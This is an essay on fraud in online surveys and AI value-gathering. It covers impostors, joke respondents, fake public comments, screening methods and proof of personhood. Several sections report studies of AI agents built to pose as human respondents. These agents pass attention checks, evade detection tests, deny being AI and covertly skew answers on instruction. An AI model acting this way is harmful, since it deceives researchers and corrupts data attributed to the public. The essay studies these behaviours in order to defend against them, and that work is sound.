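Lying about where one lives is different from lying about one's culture. If a Kenyan mathematician checks proofs through an Italian account, the client may have good reason to object, but the false location doesn't make the checking less accurate. If a worker is instead asked which of two answers about family duties is better, and the developer files the choice under "Italy", the false location becomes a false cultural label, even though the worker may have answered sincerely and never claimed to be Italian.

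The effect on a comparison between countries is easy to calculate. Let $I$ be the share of Italians who prefer an answer, $K$ the share of Kenyans, and $r$ the proportion of Italian accounts that Kenyans operate. The measured difference is

$$(1-r)I+rK-K=(1-r)(I-K)$$

If Kenyans held a fifth of the supposedly Italian accounts, a real difference of 40 points between the countries would look like 32. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the countries are similar enough for one model to serve both. Workers who guessed how Italians would answer could instead make the difference look larger than it is.

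A location check won't catch someone who lives where they say but lies about their religion or ethnicity. An Italian who has moved to Nairobi would fail a check for living in Italy but may still know Italian values well. Organisers who want to compare cultures need to decide whether to define membership by residence, birthplace or upbringing before they can say what counts as a false answer.

Everyday vocabulary sometimes reveals a false location. Kennedy and colleagues describe a 2018 study by TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run surveys, in which supposedly American workers saw a picture of an eggplant. Of those whose traffic came through server farms, which can hide a user's location, 89% called it a "brinjal", the usual name in India. Of the other workers, 96% called it an eggplant.

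Workers also make false claims about their qualifications. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore describes an *Inc.* magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, contributors to a programme meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that nobody checked whether people had the degrees that projects required, and that many who submitted nonsense were still paid. Some who were caught returned with their location hidden.

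Scale AI said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before clients received the data, so it is unclear how much bad material reached Google. Memos reportedly told staff to respond by rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. In a value collection meant to represent those countries, such a rule would have excluded the people the project needed.

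### Claims made as a joke

Some teenagers lie on school questionnaires even though they usually gain nothing by it. Undark reports that they have falsely claimed to be blind, to belong to gangs or to have had several pregnancies. Researchers call them mischievous responders. They are a particular problem for studies of minorities because those who falsely claim an unusual identity tend to claim unusual behaviour as well. Suppose that 5% of a small group's real members use a certain drug, but mischievous responders make up a quarter of those who say they belong, and all of them claim to use it. The survey would then put drug use in the group at almost 29%.

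Researchers discovered the problem in Add Health, a large American study that questioned adolescents at school and later interviewed many of them at home. *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Non-Adopted Adolescents in a National Sample* (Fan et al., 2002) compared the two sets of answers and found that about a fifth of the pupils who had said at school that they were adopted were not. When these pupils were excluded, many of the apparent differences between adopted and other adolescents shrank. CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, notes similar problems with the pupils' answers about their immigration status.

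Few studies can check answers against a home interview. In *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, Robinson-Cimpian (2014) instead looked for pupils who gave several improbable answers to questions unrelated to the identity under study. He then recalculated the differences between groups without the pupils whose answers were most suspicious. In a sample of 11,829 pupils aged roughly 14 to 18, every difference he examined by sexual identity, gender identity and physical disability changed substantially when he left those pupils out.

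This method can't prove that any individual was joking. A real member of a minority may lead an unusual life, and removing such people would make the group look more like everyone else than it is. Some differences also remain. When Cimpian and colleagues (2018) applied a related method to national data on gay, lesbian and bisexual pupils, differences in drug use among boys shrank considerably, while those in bullying and suicidal thoughts shrank much less.

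Most AI value collections recruit paid adults. Nobody has measured how many of them are joking, but adults do joke in polls. According to Undark, the political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Jesse Lopez classed more than half of the people who said they believed in Pizzagate and other conspiracy theories as survey trolls. An open website that asks strangers how a chatbot should behave seems likely to attract such trolls.

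### Claims made to influence a decision

The largest known case of political fraud in a public consultation involved invented participants more than false claims of group membership. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. In *Fake Comments* (2021), the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

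More than 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign to repeal net neutrality that broadband companies had funded. Firms working for the campaign were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but to get paid, most of the firms made up people's consent and attached real names and addresses to the comments. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Sponsors of a political campaign can thus cause fraud on a huge scale without asking for it, if they pay contractors by the signature. A 19-year-old college student, acting out of conviction, used software to submit over 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

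Most of the fake comments in 2017 used stock phrases, which helped investigators find them, but AI has removed that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, had an early language model write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted 1,001 of them, more than half the comments the government received, before telling officials and withdrawing them. He reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* that people did no better than chance when asked to tell them from human comments.

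More recently, Southern California's air-quality regulator received over 20,000 emails opposing rules to phase out gas heaters. Its board rejected the rules in 2025. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help campaigns write such messages. Staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the emails. This shows that some of the names were false, but not how many. Using AI to put a real opinion into words isn't fraud, but a regulator who sees only the text can't tell such an email from one sent under a false name.

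Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate capture of an AI value-gathering exercise. The known abuses of AI training work, including the account trade and the spam at Scale AI, were done for money. There may have been no captures because these exercises have had too little visible influence to be worth attacking, or because panel companies choose whom to invite, so an outsider can't simply join as they could at the FCC. But a capture could also have gone unnoticed, because the organisers mostly checked only the quality of answers.

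In *Comments on “Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents”*, Elliott (2024) warns that people who want to influence the results can target opt-in surveys. They might get past the panel companies by buying accounts on the black market. In the earlier example with 1,000 participants, nine impostors were enough to overturn a max-min result. At the $70 that AlgorithmWatch's unreliable seller asked for an Outlier account, nine accounts would cost $630. The buyer would still have to get all nine invited to the right study, which is probably harder.

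## Screening out insincere people and AI agents

People who join a study under a false identity still have to pass the organisers' quality checks. Almost all of these checks look for carelessness or automation, and hardly any test whether people belong to the group they named. These checks still matter for group data because bogus respondents often claim to belong to small groups.

### What each check can catch

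The oldest checks use timing and answer patterns. Organisers remove speeders, who finish faster than anyone could read the questions, and straightliners, who pick the same option every time. Pew Research Center reports that these checks missed most bogus respondents, both in its own studies and in other people's. Professional survey-takers can learn to slow down and vary their answers. The checks can also flag sincere people, such as a participant who gives all four responses to a prompt the same rating because they seem equally good.

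An attention check is a question with an instruction buried in it, such as to choose "disagree" regardless of one's opinion. It catches people who aren't reading, but honest people fail it too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that in 2022 Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of their Mechanical Turk responses came from humans. Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, objected that real people fail attention checks about as often as those participants had, and that the survey was long, boring and badly paid. In studies between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, invited people whose answers looked automated to video interviews. He found people in other countries, some of whom spoke little or no English, taking surveys for money.

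Trap questions, like the one about nuclear submarines, ask about something almost nobody has done. They work because many bogus respondents say yes to everything. They cannot catch an impostor who tells only one lie, such as a man who says he is a woman to get into a study, because he has no reason to answer the trap question falsely.

Organisers can also ask for written answers and check them for gibberish, irrelevant remarks and duplicates. In *AI-powered fraud and the erosion of online survey integrity*, Pinzón, Koundinya and colleagues (2024) tried this on two surveys of Californian farmers. They sent personal links to farmers on verified lists, whose answers they treated as genuine, and shared an open link through newsletters and social media. In the first survey, they identified 30% of the open-link responses as fraudulent from the written answers alone. Many of these answers read like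 a textbook or copied phrases from the survey, and some used words such as "plantations" and "typhoons", which don't fit California.

In the second survey, which started about two months later, the same kind of reading exposed only 10%. The fraudulent answers had become more relevant and more consistent with each other, and many people had left every written question blank. The team therefore emailed participants and asked them to repeat details they had given three to six months earlier, but some fraudsters were able to do so. Reading the answers to both surveys took about 70 hours, which is feasible for 3,000 responses but not for the hundreds of thousands of comparisons in a large training dataset.

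Device and address data are easier to check. Survey software can record a participant's internet address, approximate location and browser, and organisers can look for duplicates. Among the 31 signs of fraud that Pinzón and colleagues tested, some of the best were an improbable location, submissions that arrived right after one another, and the structure of the email address. But people in one household or student hall often share an internet address, and NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by a research organisation at the University of Chicago, warns that strict checks like these can bias a sample. Location checks also fail when a participant uses a residential proxy.

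Some companies run several automated checks that people must pass before the survey opens. This saves organisers from paying for answers they will throw away, but it checks people only at the start. According to NORC, some fraudsters answer the screening questions themselves and leave the rest to a bot. Organisers could make the right screening answers harder to guess by hiding the survey's subject until people have passed, but that may conflict with informed consent.

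Two surveys of small groups show how an open link can let in fake responses. *Attack of the bots* (2025) describes a survey of men who have sex with men that received 13 responses in six months, all apparently genuine. After the link appeared on social media, more than 2,000 responses came in a single day, and 24 participants gave the same written answer about how using apps made them feel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) describes a survey that was expected to receive about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 a week later, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Both teams noticed the problem because so many responses arrived at once. If the podiatry survey had received only 20 fake responses on top of the 32, the researchers might well have missed them.

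### Pew's test of three methods

In a study published in August 2026, Pew Research Center compared three kinds of screening on the same people. It surveyed 11,114 American adults through an opt-in marketplace in November 2024, just after the presidential election. Pew kept respondents who failed a check in the survey, so it could calculate what the results would have been under each method. After applying each method's exclusions, it reweighted the remaining sample to match the adult population.

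The first method used four trap questions. Of all respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had invented, and 9% said they had received payments from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the United States built only two. Pew flagged the 1,963 people (18%) who said yes to at least one question.

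The second was Sentry, CloudResearch's prescreening system. It asks a few questions designed to draw out careless answers, checks a written answer for relevance and signs of automated pasting, and examines the respondent's device, location and browser. Nearly half of the respondents, 5,369 people, failed at least one of these checks. Of those who failed, 70% gave a problematic written answer and 47% said yes too readily, but only 10% shared an IP address with someone else.

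For the third method, Pew asked people for their name and home address and looked them up in a commercial voter file, a database of nearly all registered voters. About half (49%) agreed to give their details, and Pew found a match for 73% of those. This left 3,977 people, so the method removed 64% of the sample.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
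| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, aged 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| The same, Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| The same, Hispanic | 12 points | 5 points | 6 points | 16 points |

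Many of the 15 yes/no questions were about uncommon things, so practically nobody who answers truthfully should say yes to ten. The figures for trap questions are less impressive than they look, because removing people who say yes to absurd questions is bound to reduce the number who say yes to everything. The last three rows are better evidence. Careless people tend to choose whatever comes first in a list, so Pew varied the order of the options between people and measured how much the results changed. Trap questions and prescreening roughly halved this effect and also reduced the share of problematic written answers.

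Prescreening removed about 3,400 more people than the trap questions did, but the gain was broadly similar. Some of those extra people were probably sincere. Prescreening rejected the written answers of about a third of the whole sample, whereas Pew, using a different question and more lenient rules, found fault with 12%. No one knows how many sincere people any of the methods removed, because there is no independent record of who was telling the truth.

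Matching respondents to official records made Pew's data worse. Pew first dropped everyone who refused to give a name and address, but they were the more honest half of the sample. Only 3% of them had answered yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Searching for the rest in a voter file should have removed the bogus respondents among them, but 12% of the people Pew matched had still answered yes to ten or more questions. Many bogus respondents had evidently given details that matched a real voter, though the details may not have been their own.

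A sincere person may refuse to be checked against voter records because they value their privacy, and a real resident may be missing from the records because they never registered to vote. Voter records also could not have confirmed most of the labels that matter in preference gathering. A match shows that a person of a certain name, age and sex lives at an address, but it usually doesn't show their religion or whether they are gay.

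Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Voter-file matching flagged them only 6 points more often, and the gap between non-Hispanic Black and white respondents was just as large. Only the first two methods improved the data, which fits Pew's explanation that bogus respondents claim to be Hispanic.

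The data for small groups were poor even after screening. One question asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally. Among respondents who said they were Hispanic, 44% chose "not allowed" when that answer was listed first and 27% when it was listed second. Prescreening, which did best of the three methods for this group, reduced the difference from 17 points to 7. A developer using such data to learn how Hispanic Americans think a chatbot should discuss immigration would still have got a sizeable error.

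Screening can also expose an error that bogus answers had been hiding. Before screening, Trump and Harris were tied at 48%, close to the true result, which Trump won by about two points. Harris led by three points after screening with trap questions, by six after prescreening and by seven after matching. The sample had too many Harris voters, and bogus respondents had masked this by mostly claiming to have voted for Trump. In an earlier study of the 2020 election, similar respondents claimed to have voted for Biden, so they may just name whoever won. Organisers therefore can't count on bogus answers to cancel each other out, and they can't judge a screening method by whether the headline result looks right.

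Screening can also fail because the checks aren't running. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a YouGov survey that seemed to show a religious revival in Britain, especially among the young. In it, 12% of people in England and Wales said they went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that the charity withdrew the survey about a year later, in 2026, after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the data. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* says that, because of human error, significant parts of YouGov's quality controls had not been working during the survey.

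### AI agents as fake members

Most of the checks so far work because bogus respondents are careless, but an AI agent can read every question carefully. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to see whether it could pass for a person. It had a persona (age, gender, race, education, income and home state) and a memory of its earlier answers.

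In 6,000 trials of 20 attention checks, the agent made ten mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never fell for a trap question, such as whether it had been elected president. It also stayed in character, making more spelling mistakes when its persona had little schooling and, as an 88-year-old, reporting that it had children but spent no time at children's sports events. Such an agent would probably pass a consistency check, which looks for contradictions between answers, more easily than many real people would.

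The most worrying result for anyone who collects values by group is that an AI agent can skew the answers without misreporting its assigned identity. Westwood told the agent to favour one party but to keep reporting its assigned party truthfully. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents hardly changed, but support for a Republican presidential candidate in 2028 rose from 38% to 97% under the pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% under the pro-Democratic one. An organiser who broke the results down by party would have seen what looked like Democrats changing their minds. An agent could presumably do the same with religion or ethnicity.

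Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 election, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The arithmetic is simple. If one candidate leads by a fraction $m$ of $n$ respondents, the number of fake votes $k$ for the other candidate must satisfy

$$k > m\,n$$

With 1,599 respondents, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 10 to 52 fake answers correspond to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. The estimate reflects how close the polls were as much as it reflects AI, and the same number of dishonest humans would have had the same effect. AI lowers the cost, which Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* puts at five cents per fake answer, or $2.60 for 52. Distorting a small group's results takes even fewer fake answers, as with the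 nine impostors who could overturn a max-min result among 1,000 participants.

Critics think Westwood overstated how easily a fake respondent could get into a survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that he gave his agent a survey to complete, whereas a real attacker would need accounts that survive on a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific follow each account over time and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Litman likewise considers a real attack much harder than what Westwood tested. Westwood acknowledges that attackers would have to create accounts and be selected for the poll. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld his code, so nobody else can test his claims. Withholding it is defensible because others could use the tool for fraud, but it means readers have to rely on his description.

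### How many AI agents are already taking part

Gordon and colleagues looked for AI agents in real survey samples in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples of 400 from ten platforms and ran an automated check developed by Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the check flagged about 16% of the 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of the about 4,800 responses from the other 12 samples.

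The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the flagged accounts were mostly old-fashioned scripted bots rather than modern AI. They found that the quality of human answers varied much more between platforms, and consider this the bigger problem.

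Westwood objects that Prolific paid for the study and has a financial stake in the outcome. Gordon and a co-author work for the company, and a third author used to advise it. Prolific also hasn't given outside researchers access to the detector, so they can't verify the result. Westwood says he declined an invitation to take part. These objections are serious, but they don't show that the finding is wrong. Retraction Watch also quotes Natalia Pinzón, who led the study of Californian farmers and wasn't involved in this one, calling the analysis rigorous.

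In a pilot, the detector identified all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With samples this small, it could still miss up to 2.4% of AI surveys and wrongly flag up to 2.4% of human ones. More importantly, the researchers chose the five AI agents themselves, and one was Prolific's own. The detector might miss an agent unlike those five, and the survey of platforms would then count it as human. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings on the platforms, so less selective organisers may get worse samples.

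*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures and publishes its tests. The team tried 12 ways of detecting AI on several kinds of AI agent and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Seven were useless because either the agents passed them or at least 16% of real people failed. The other five measured things such as typing rhythm, or whether a participant reacted to text that only a machine would read. The team then used these five on seven online survey platforms.

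| Source | Responses | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These rates are much higher than those Gordon and colleagues found, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues also caught humans who pasted text from elsewhere. The samples are also small. Prolific's 6% is 12 people and does not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, was by far the worst in both studies.

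The suspicious answers did change the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Participants who failed the tests gave an average of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. When the researchers removed the failures, the average on Mechanical Turk fell from 2.33 to 1.22, no longer significantly different from that of the people tested in person. Developers ask similar questions when they gather values. If agents answer them, a company could end up training one AI model on another model's answers and attributing them to the public.

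Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey, but never caught one whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, conclude that cost is the main protection at present, and that it won't last as AI gets cheaper. Cost doesn't protect against someone who wants influence instead of money, who could run nine fake members of a small group for about $56 at $6.23 each.

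Publishing a test therefore weakens it, but if it is kept secret, as Prolific does, outsiders can't check it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests. This should help, because *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that different models struggle with different parts of attention checks. Some agents can be caught by asking whether they are AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that operate a web browser often admitted to being AI and refused to complete surveys meant for people. But Westwood's agent, which was told to behave like a person, never admitted to being AI.

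Checking the wording of answers is less promising. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors of machine-written text easily recognise simple uses of AI, but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person. Cues from how a respondent behaves across the survey worked better. Text detectors also mistake some human writing for AI writing, and research cited by NORC found a bias against people who write English as a second language. A project that gathers values from many countries would therefore exclude some of the people it most needs.

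Researchers have also raised false alarms. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots were already present in one of its Prolific datasets. The researchers later accepted a critic's demonstration that those patterns weren't sufficient evidence.

Many real people also use AI to help them answer. In one study that NORC describes, 34% of participants said they had used a language model for written questions, often to express themselves better. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with a written question, though this doesn't prove they used AI. People who use AI this way may belong to the group they declared, but their answers may be less their own, because text from language models varies less than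 people's writing and tends towards the most common opinions.

Organisers can avoid many insincere participants and AI agents by choosing whom to invite. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by post from randomly chosen addresses, and members take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so the same fraud would bring in $22. Political manipulators are kept out too, because nobody can volunteer for the panel. But random recruitment is expensive, and a sample of 1,000 would still include only a few people from a very small group.

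### Why expected opinions make a bad test

None of these checks can distinguish a real member of a religion from someone who falsely but convincingly claims to be one. Developers may be tempted to judge by people's opinions instead, and suspect anyone who doesn't answer as a member of the group is expected to.

In the earlier example of jokes about religion, suppose an organiser is sure that people in group D object to such jokes, and removes everyone in the group who approves of *Tell*. The organiser would remove two of the 20 true members and about 13 of the 20 careless outsiders who had declared themselves members.

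Of the 15 people removed, 13 would be impostors, so the test would look accurate. But seven impostors would remain, and the test would have removed the only two true members who disagreed with their group. Measured approval of *Tell* in D would be zero, when the truth is 10%. The test would also stop the nine impostors who could have overturned the max-min result, but only by excluding everyone in D who approves of *Tell*, which means the organisers would have decided D's view before asking.

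Few organisers would do this so openly, but common methods for removing bad data can have a similar effect. They score each person by how well their answers agree with other people's and drop the lowest scorers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers by other means. In one dataset, 123 people had rated how harmful 350 conversations with AI were, and 19 of the raters were spammers.

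The methods often removed people who disagreed and left the spammers in. Most spammers' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of genuine raters. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and someone who always gives the most popular answer will often agree with other people. On the second dataset, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their own experiences, none of the methods classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues found it best to remove fewer than 5% of raters this way, because beyond that, every method moved the average answer further from that of the genuine raters. That limit leaves most spammers in, since they made up 15% to 19% of the raters in these datasets.

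*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model designed to separate spam from real disagreement by allowing for subpopulations that see things differently. In simulations it did this well in most conditions, while standard models made good annotators look bad. It worked less well when too few members of the minority had rated an item, which is usual for a small group. If organisers define the subpopulations by declared identity, impostors' ratings also influence what the model treats as the minority's view. The model may also preserve a minority's shared opinion without protecting a person who disagrees with that minority.

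Too much agreement can also look suspicious. Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* describes a proposal to detect groups of AI personas by looking for statistically unlikely coordination. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest watching for answers that become more alike, since copies of one AI model vary less than people do. This could reveal a large influx of agents even when each answer looks normal. But members of a small religious group may agree because they share a religion, so unusual agreement is a reason to examine the accounts, not proof that they are fake.

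An impostor who knows what answers organisers expect can give them, sometimes more reliably than real members do. In the experiment with phone cases, the men who posed as women expressed a stronger preference for pink than the women did. AI agents are likely to be even better at this. According to Pew Research Center, studies have found that AI tends to stereotype groups and to understate how much people disagree. An agent posing as a devout believer would probably give the answers organisers expect, while a real believer with unusual opinions would fail the test.

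## Making sure each participant is a distinct person

Organisers can also check the accounts as well as the answers, so that nobody takes part twice. This requires proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. Such proof would stop one operator from answering through forty accounts, even if each one sounded convincing.

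### Why an open system cannot count people

The term "sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for each other without a central server. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it, but the copies offer no protection if one operator controls all of those machines. Organisers who count twenty accounts as twenty opinions run the same risk, because one person may control all the accounts.

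In Douceur's model, computers know each other only through messages, and no authority hands out identities. Two newcomers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time limit. He proved four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ten participants.
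- If the tests don't all take place at the same time, an attacker can pass as any number of participants by solving one puzzle after another.
- If the network also admits anyone for whom a set number of members vouch, that many dishonest members can admit as many invented ones as they like.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak attacker can collect vouchers for several identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it could get 100.

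CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, have the second of these limits. One person can solve forty of them in an afternoon, and AI can now solve them too.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and all test each other at the same time, conditions that no large network can meet. Designers of many systems rely on such an authority without realising it. A website that allows one vote per internet address depends on the bodies that allocate addresses, and a change in how they do so can make its count unreliable. Researchers who recruit through Prolific depend on Prolific's identity checks.

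*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for an authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice, staff have to check people by hand or in person, which is expensive. They also have to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Documents, contacts and meetings

In a document check, a participant usually photographs a passport or identity card and then their own face. The checking company compares the two pictures and can refuse a document it has seen before. Passing the check shows that someone who looks like the holder had the document, or at least a picture of it. It is weaker evidence that the person has only one account, since someone with two nationalities may have two passports.

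Document checks are fairly cheap for organisers because a government has already paid to verify people's identities. But they put participants' privacy at risk, because they can link a person's legal name to their answers about religion or politics, and they exclude people without documents. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Personhood credentials* that selfie and video checks often fail against capable AI.

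Organisers can instead map which accounts are connected to each other in a social network. Someone running a thousand fake accounts can easily link them to each other, but has to persuade real people to accept links from them. Fakes therefore tend to form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else, and software can look for such clusters. Passing this check shows only that an account is well connected to accounts the organisers already trust. Participants have to reveal whom they know, and the method fails if real people accept requests from strangers. It can also mistake a small religious community, whose members mostly know each other, for a cluster of fakes, which is a serious drawback when organisers want to hear from small groups.

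In a vouching system, members confirm that a newcomer is a real person who hasn't already joined under another name. The newcomer needs no identity documents but must know some members. If vouches from three members are enough, three dishonest members can admit any number of fakes. Limiting how many newcomers each member may vouch for doesn't solve this. If the limit is three or more, each fake member can give at least as many vouches as it took to admit it, so the number of fakes can keep growing. If the limit is lower, the genuine community eventually stops growing too.

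In-person events rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Organisers hold meetings in many towns at the same hour, close the doors, and give everyone present one token for taking part online. This meets Douceur's condition that all tests happen at the same time, and nobody has to give a name. But people have to travel, which excludes many who are ill, care for someone or live far away. A dishonest organiser can also hand out extra tokens, and participants can sell theirs.

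### Biometric enrolment and the case of World

In biometric enrolment, a device measures part of a person's body, usually the face or the irises, and software compares the result with everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person gets an account. This is direct evidence of uniqueness, but errors become more common as the system grows. If two different people match with probability $e$, and $N$ people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

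$$1-(1-e)^N$$

With an error rate of one in a billion and 20 million people enrolled, the system would turn away about 2% of newcomers.

The best-known system of this kind is World, which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. A spherical device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises before World issues them a World ID. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), the project started as Worldcoin and gave cryptocurrency to anyone willing to have their eyes scanned. Its makers now promote it mainly as a way to prove that someone online is human.

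In October 2026 World made its identity check available to Zoom's business customers. The software compares the Orb's picture of a person's face with a new selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge marks the participant as human. The badge lasts 24 hours by default and up to 30 days if the employer chooses. World offers to install Orbs in its clients' offices, and several financial firms are trying the product. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World has also launched tools for banks, including verification of AI agents. World had not named any bank as a customer.

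Regulators have objected to the data World collects and to how it obtains consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, because it had induced people to consent by giving them cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy commission reached a similar conclusion about consent in October 2025 and issued a cease-and-desist order. Torpey also lists Spain, Portugal and Indonesia among the countries whose authorities have acted against World.

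Yoti, another biometric company, is withdrawing its digital identity app from Spain while it appeals against a €950,000 fine from the data protection authority (Burt, 2026, *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*). Existing users can keep the app but will get no updates (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*).

Because of these disputes, a project that required a biometric account would have trouble recruiting in the countries concerned. It would also lose people who distrust iris scanners, and they may well have distinctive views on how AI should behave. If OpenAI required a World ID, it would also have a conflict of interest, since its chief executive co-founded the company that decides who counts as a distinct person.

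### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites work together.

The process starts offline. An issuer, such as a government that already gives each resident a tax number, checks that the person is real and has no credential yet. It then places a credential containing a secret key on the person's phone. When the person signs up to a website, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the phone holds a valid credential. The phone also calculates a pseudonym, typically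 with a one-way function $F$ of the secret key $k$ and the name of the website:

$$\text{pseudonym}=F(k,\ \text{website})$$

A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given website, so a second attempt to register fails. On another website the pseudonym is different, and nobody can work out $k$ from either one. Developers collecting values could use this to accept one set of answers per person without learning anyone's name, which is useful when the questions concern religion or politics.

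Adler and colleagues argue that AI cannot fake such credentials, because it can't turn up in person or break modern cryptography. They don't require biometrics, and they favour having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single body controls who may take part. Having several issuers weakens the guarantee somewhat, because someone with a credential from each of five issuers can register five times unless the issuers coordinate. That is still far fewer accounts than the thousands an operator could create on an open website. People who can't get a credential from any issuer would be shut out, and Adler and colleagues list equal access among the problems designers still have to manage.

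### What a unique account does not prove

These methods all check whether an account belongs to one person. They don't show whether that person is sincere, and most don't show which groups the person belongs to. A passport shows nationality and age, but a man who falsely says he is a Buddhist will pass a passport check, an iris scan and a zero-knowledge proof. Proof of personhood would admit all nine impostors who could overturn the earlier max-min result, because each was a different person with one account.

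It also doesn't show who is answering. Rented and sold accounts pass. For example, in the trade in Outlier accounts, a real resident completed the identity check and someone abroad did the work. Organisers can make this harder by asking for a new face scan at the start of each session, which requires the account's owner to be present. The owner can still let another person or an AI agent take over after the scan.

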